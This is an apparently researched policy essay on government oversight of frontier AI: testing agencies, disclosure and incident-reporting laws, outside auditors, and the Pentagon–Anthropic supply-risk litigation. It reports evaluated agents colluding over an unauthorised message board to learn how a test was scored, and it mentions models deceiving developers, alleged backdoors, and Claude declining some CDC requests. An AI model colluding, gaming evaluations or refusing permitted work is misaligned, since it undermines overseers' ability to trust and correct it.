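The centre could hire people from several developers and keep each of them away from tests of a former employer's models. This is easier with more staff, because a team of 30 cyber specialists can spare one whenever an Anthropic model arrives, while a team of three hardly can. A bigger budget would therefore help with independence as well as skill. More money might not have saved Burns, however. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so officials may have objected more to his link with that company than to his links with the industry.

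Even a well-funded government testing agency would depend on developers for access to unreleased models, as UK AISI does. But AISI's staff could build a cyber test that no developer had. An agency with such staff can also examine open-weight models without anyone's permission, and would learn more from any access that a law or contract provided.

CAISI's position inside the government is weak too. In May, Tom's Hardware reported that the centre had no permanent legal standing and that bills to change that had not passed. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make the centre a permanent unit of NIST. Egan and colleagues went further, recommending that it become the lead agency for AI risks across the federal government. However, the White House's July 2026 list of participants in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse included the centre's parent, the Commerce Department, but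 not the centre itself.

### Legal duties to disclose

Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and any other information needed to check whether the provider is complying with the EU AI Act. Article 91 of the Act grants this power but doesn't fix a deadline, so the Commission sets one in each request.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Office can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, which would help if its own staff lacked the skill.

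The Commission could first use these powers on 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it might not cover a model that a company is still using only internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for 42 days.

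California's SB 53 covers some of that earlier period. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred. The EU Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

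The Medicare case shows how much it matters when such a reporting deadline starts. OpenAI learned of the access sometime in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| If OpenAI found out on | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | Notice on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 4 August | 16 August | 37 days late on the first, 25 days late on the second |
| 31 August | 3 September | 15 September | 7 days late on the first, 5 days early on the second |

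OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline whichever day in August it found out, but would have met a 15-day deadline if it found out on or after 26 August. This is only an illustration, because neither state's law requires a company to notify Australia and New York's was not yet in force. The episode probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in California, because the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely.

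Neither reporting deadline would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew of the incident, and a strict deadline might even discourage a company from looking for incidents. Governments can respond by regulating the search as well. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits, and an auditor can ask whether a company keeps adequate records and how often anyone checks them. Anthropic found its own three break-ins by reviewing old test runs, so an auditor could reasonably ask other developers when they last did the same.

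Employees can also give governments this knowledge. Egan and colleagues want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers, and California law already protects some of them. An engineer who knows that her company has ignored a worrying result can report it even if no official would have thought to ask about it. Whistleblowing costs governments little money, but it depends on employees being willing to risk their careers, and a single employee may misunderstand what she has seen.

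Opponents of legal duties argue that lawmakers can't foresee which facts will matter, and that companies will spend their time producing documents nobody needs. The EU's approach partly meets this objection, because an official can ask a new question without waiting for a new law. But she has to know enough to ask the right one. If she requests a list of dangerous capabilities, for example, the company might truthfully report that its tests found none, when she should have asked which tests it had run.

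### Outside evaluators and auditors

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study risks from AI, published reports on the Hugging Face attack on the same day in August as OpenAI did. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the attack was aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers.

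Few government agencies have people who could read 70,000 messages between AI agents and work out what happened. Outside evaluators can therefore provide skills that the government would need years to build. They can also investigate an embarrassing event for which they were not responsible. But OpenAI owned the systems and the records, so METR and Redwood could investigate only with its cooperation.

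Readers of an outside evaluation need to know who paid for it. METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, although companies have given it free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator whose reports upset a developer may not get access to the next model, and without access it has little to publish.

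In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months and hear everyday remarks that rarely reach official documents. She might learn more than government testers who receive a finished model 30 days before release. But she might also come to see the company's staff as colleagues, which was part of the worry about Burns. The pledges are also voluntary, and the Associated Press points out that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations.

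The White House accord signed that month also relies on outsiders. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies committed to internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by their boards. President Trump called the standards "morally binding". The companies hire their own auditors, so a strict auditor could lose its client to a more accommodating one. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, and the government would learn nothing from an audit report that goes only to the board.

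Financial auditing has the same weakness, because a company pays the firm that checks its accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the audit firms. A similar law for AI could let developers pay for the audit but require them to give the auditor whatever it needs. The report could go to a public agency as well as the developer's board. The agency would still need a few people who can recognise a poor audit.

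Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. Such a body could draw on companies' engineers and pay them properly. But each developer would help set rules for its rivals, and the largest might favour tests that a small newcomer couldn't afford. FINRA answers to a federal regulator partly for that reason. NDTV notes that the proposed work is close to CAISSI's existing job of setting standards and evaluating models.

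Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would play if companies had their own evaluators. One answer is that a public agency could check an auditor's work by repeating a sample of it, choosing the models and tasks without telling the developer in advance. If its results differed sharply from the auditor's, it would know where to look more closely.

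### The Pentagon and Anthropic

As a customer, the Pentagon had already learned a good deal about Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. They gave each version prompts resembling real work and compared its behaviour with that of other models and people. Anthropic responded to feedback but did not run the tests.

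Once a Claude model was in use on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts. Although the company knew more about how Claude had been developed, the military therefore knew more about how it was using Claude. The Pentagon gained this information advantage without needing a law.

Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. In an email on 15 January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's limits came from its "understanding of how these particular models behave", and that the company wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise in its own operations. In effect, he was claiming that Anthropic understood its models better than the Pentagon did.

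Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

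Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated the company on 3 March under two laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden backdoors. Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record that explained, even in general terms, how Anthropic could do this.

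On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, a second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

Much of the technical explanation in the case came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business. He stated that the company couldn't access, change or shut down a model after deployment, and the government offered no evidence to contradict him. Although the Pentagon had the power to exclude Anthropic from defence work, the government's lawyers relied in court on his description of the Pentagon's own testing of the company's product.

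The people at the Pentagon who tested Claude presumably knew more about it than the memorandum contained. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext for punishing Anthropic for its criticism. If she was right, officials had little reason to consult their own experts, and more knowledge might not have changed the decision.

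### Two courts and two kinds of risk

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside the designation made under the first law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court didn't dispute Lin's view that the first law requires a bad motive, but held that the 2018 act doesn't require one.

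The judges in the majority focused on how companies make new models. Anthropic had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon couldn't be expected to use old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

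Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that, at the hearing in May, a government lawyer warned of restrictions inside Claude "that the government isn't aware of" and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". On this view, the Pentagon's lack of knowledge about Claude was itself a reason to exclude it.

That is a sensible worry for a customer who may have to rely on a model in battle. The court also had an example from 2025, when Claude unexpectedly declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. If unpredictability is enough to exclude a supplier, it would also exclude the supplier of any model the Pentagon bought instead. Switching gives the Pentagon a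 supplier it trusts more, but no better understanding of how the model works.

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the 2018 act as covering only subversive and deceptive conduct. She expected Anthropic's replacement to face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

The designation under the 2018 act therefore stands for now. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it and stop if the department tells them to. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's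 Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What pressure does to the flow of information

The Pentagon also held an Anthropic executive's question against the company. The executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. But Michael cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working.

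Coercion can make a company hand over a product but also make it less willing to explain the product's faults. A company that sees a competitor treated this way may stop asking how the military uses its model, and could then fail to warn officials that the model is unreliable at a particular task. It might also stop writing down its doubts, because the government could later use a note about a weakness as a reason to exclude it.

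MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports on an October court filing by 17 former officials from both parties' administrations. They argued that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards and cause the government to lose access to advanced AI. As an example of what the government might lose, they cited Claude Mythos, in which the Pentagon remains interested.

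The best opposing argument is about democratic control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals case, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. This is a strong reason for officials to make the final decision about military uses. But it doesn't mean they know whether Claude can carry out those uses reliably, and they will decide better if the people who do know feel free to tell them.

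Coercion can work better when officials want something specific. According to NDTV, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models after nearly three weeks, saying the company had addressed the government's safety concerns. The pressure apparently produced changes that officials wanted, but the public can't tell whether they were good changes because it hasn't seen the evidence behind the concerns.

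### Secret tests and public checks

The Pentagon's claim about a backdoor failed in a lawsuit that required the department to produce its record. If the claim had appeared only in a classified assessment, Anthropic might have been unable to answer it, and outsiders wouldn't have known that the evidence was missing.

Classified testing is still strongly justified, because a report listing the questions that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent would help the people the test was meant to stop.

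But secrecy also protects officials and companies from embarrassment. An administration could exaggerate a danger to punish a developer it disliked, or ignore one to help a developer it favoured. A company could advertise that the government had tested its model without mentioning what the testers found. In either case, the public could not check the facts for itself.

The appointments to the president's new Super Intelligence Force have added to this concern. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other leaders include Michael, who wrote the memorandum on Anthropic. These choices helped prompt Amos Toh's objection to secrecy. Intelligence officials know more than most people about foreign threats, so putting them in charge makes some sense, but they are also used to working without publishing their reasons.

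The dispute over Claude gives limited support to one possible defence of secrecy, that Congress and the courts can check classified work on the public's behalf. The first of the two laws required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but he sent them six identical notices that discussed neither. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, partly because it was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Oversight conducted in private works poorly if the agency leaves out its reasons and judges are inclined to defer to it.

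Governments could publish much more without giving away dangerous methods. A short notice could list the model and version, how long the test lasted, which kinds of risk it covered, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The tasks and the model's answers could stay classified. For example, UK AISI published how often each model beat its Zero Energy network, which doesn't show readers how to break into a company.

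Even a score can be sensitive, because a government that announced that one chatbot was unusually helpful with biological weapons would be telling criminals which one to use. Officials could wait until the developer had repaired the safeguards and then publish the result with the date of the original test, much as security researchers often delay describing a software flaw until a patch is ready. With an open-weight model, officials might have to wait indefinitely, because people could keep running the old version after the developer released a fixed one.
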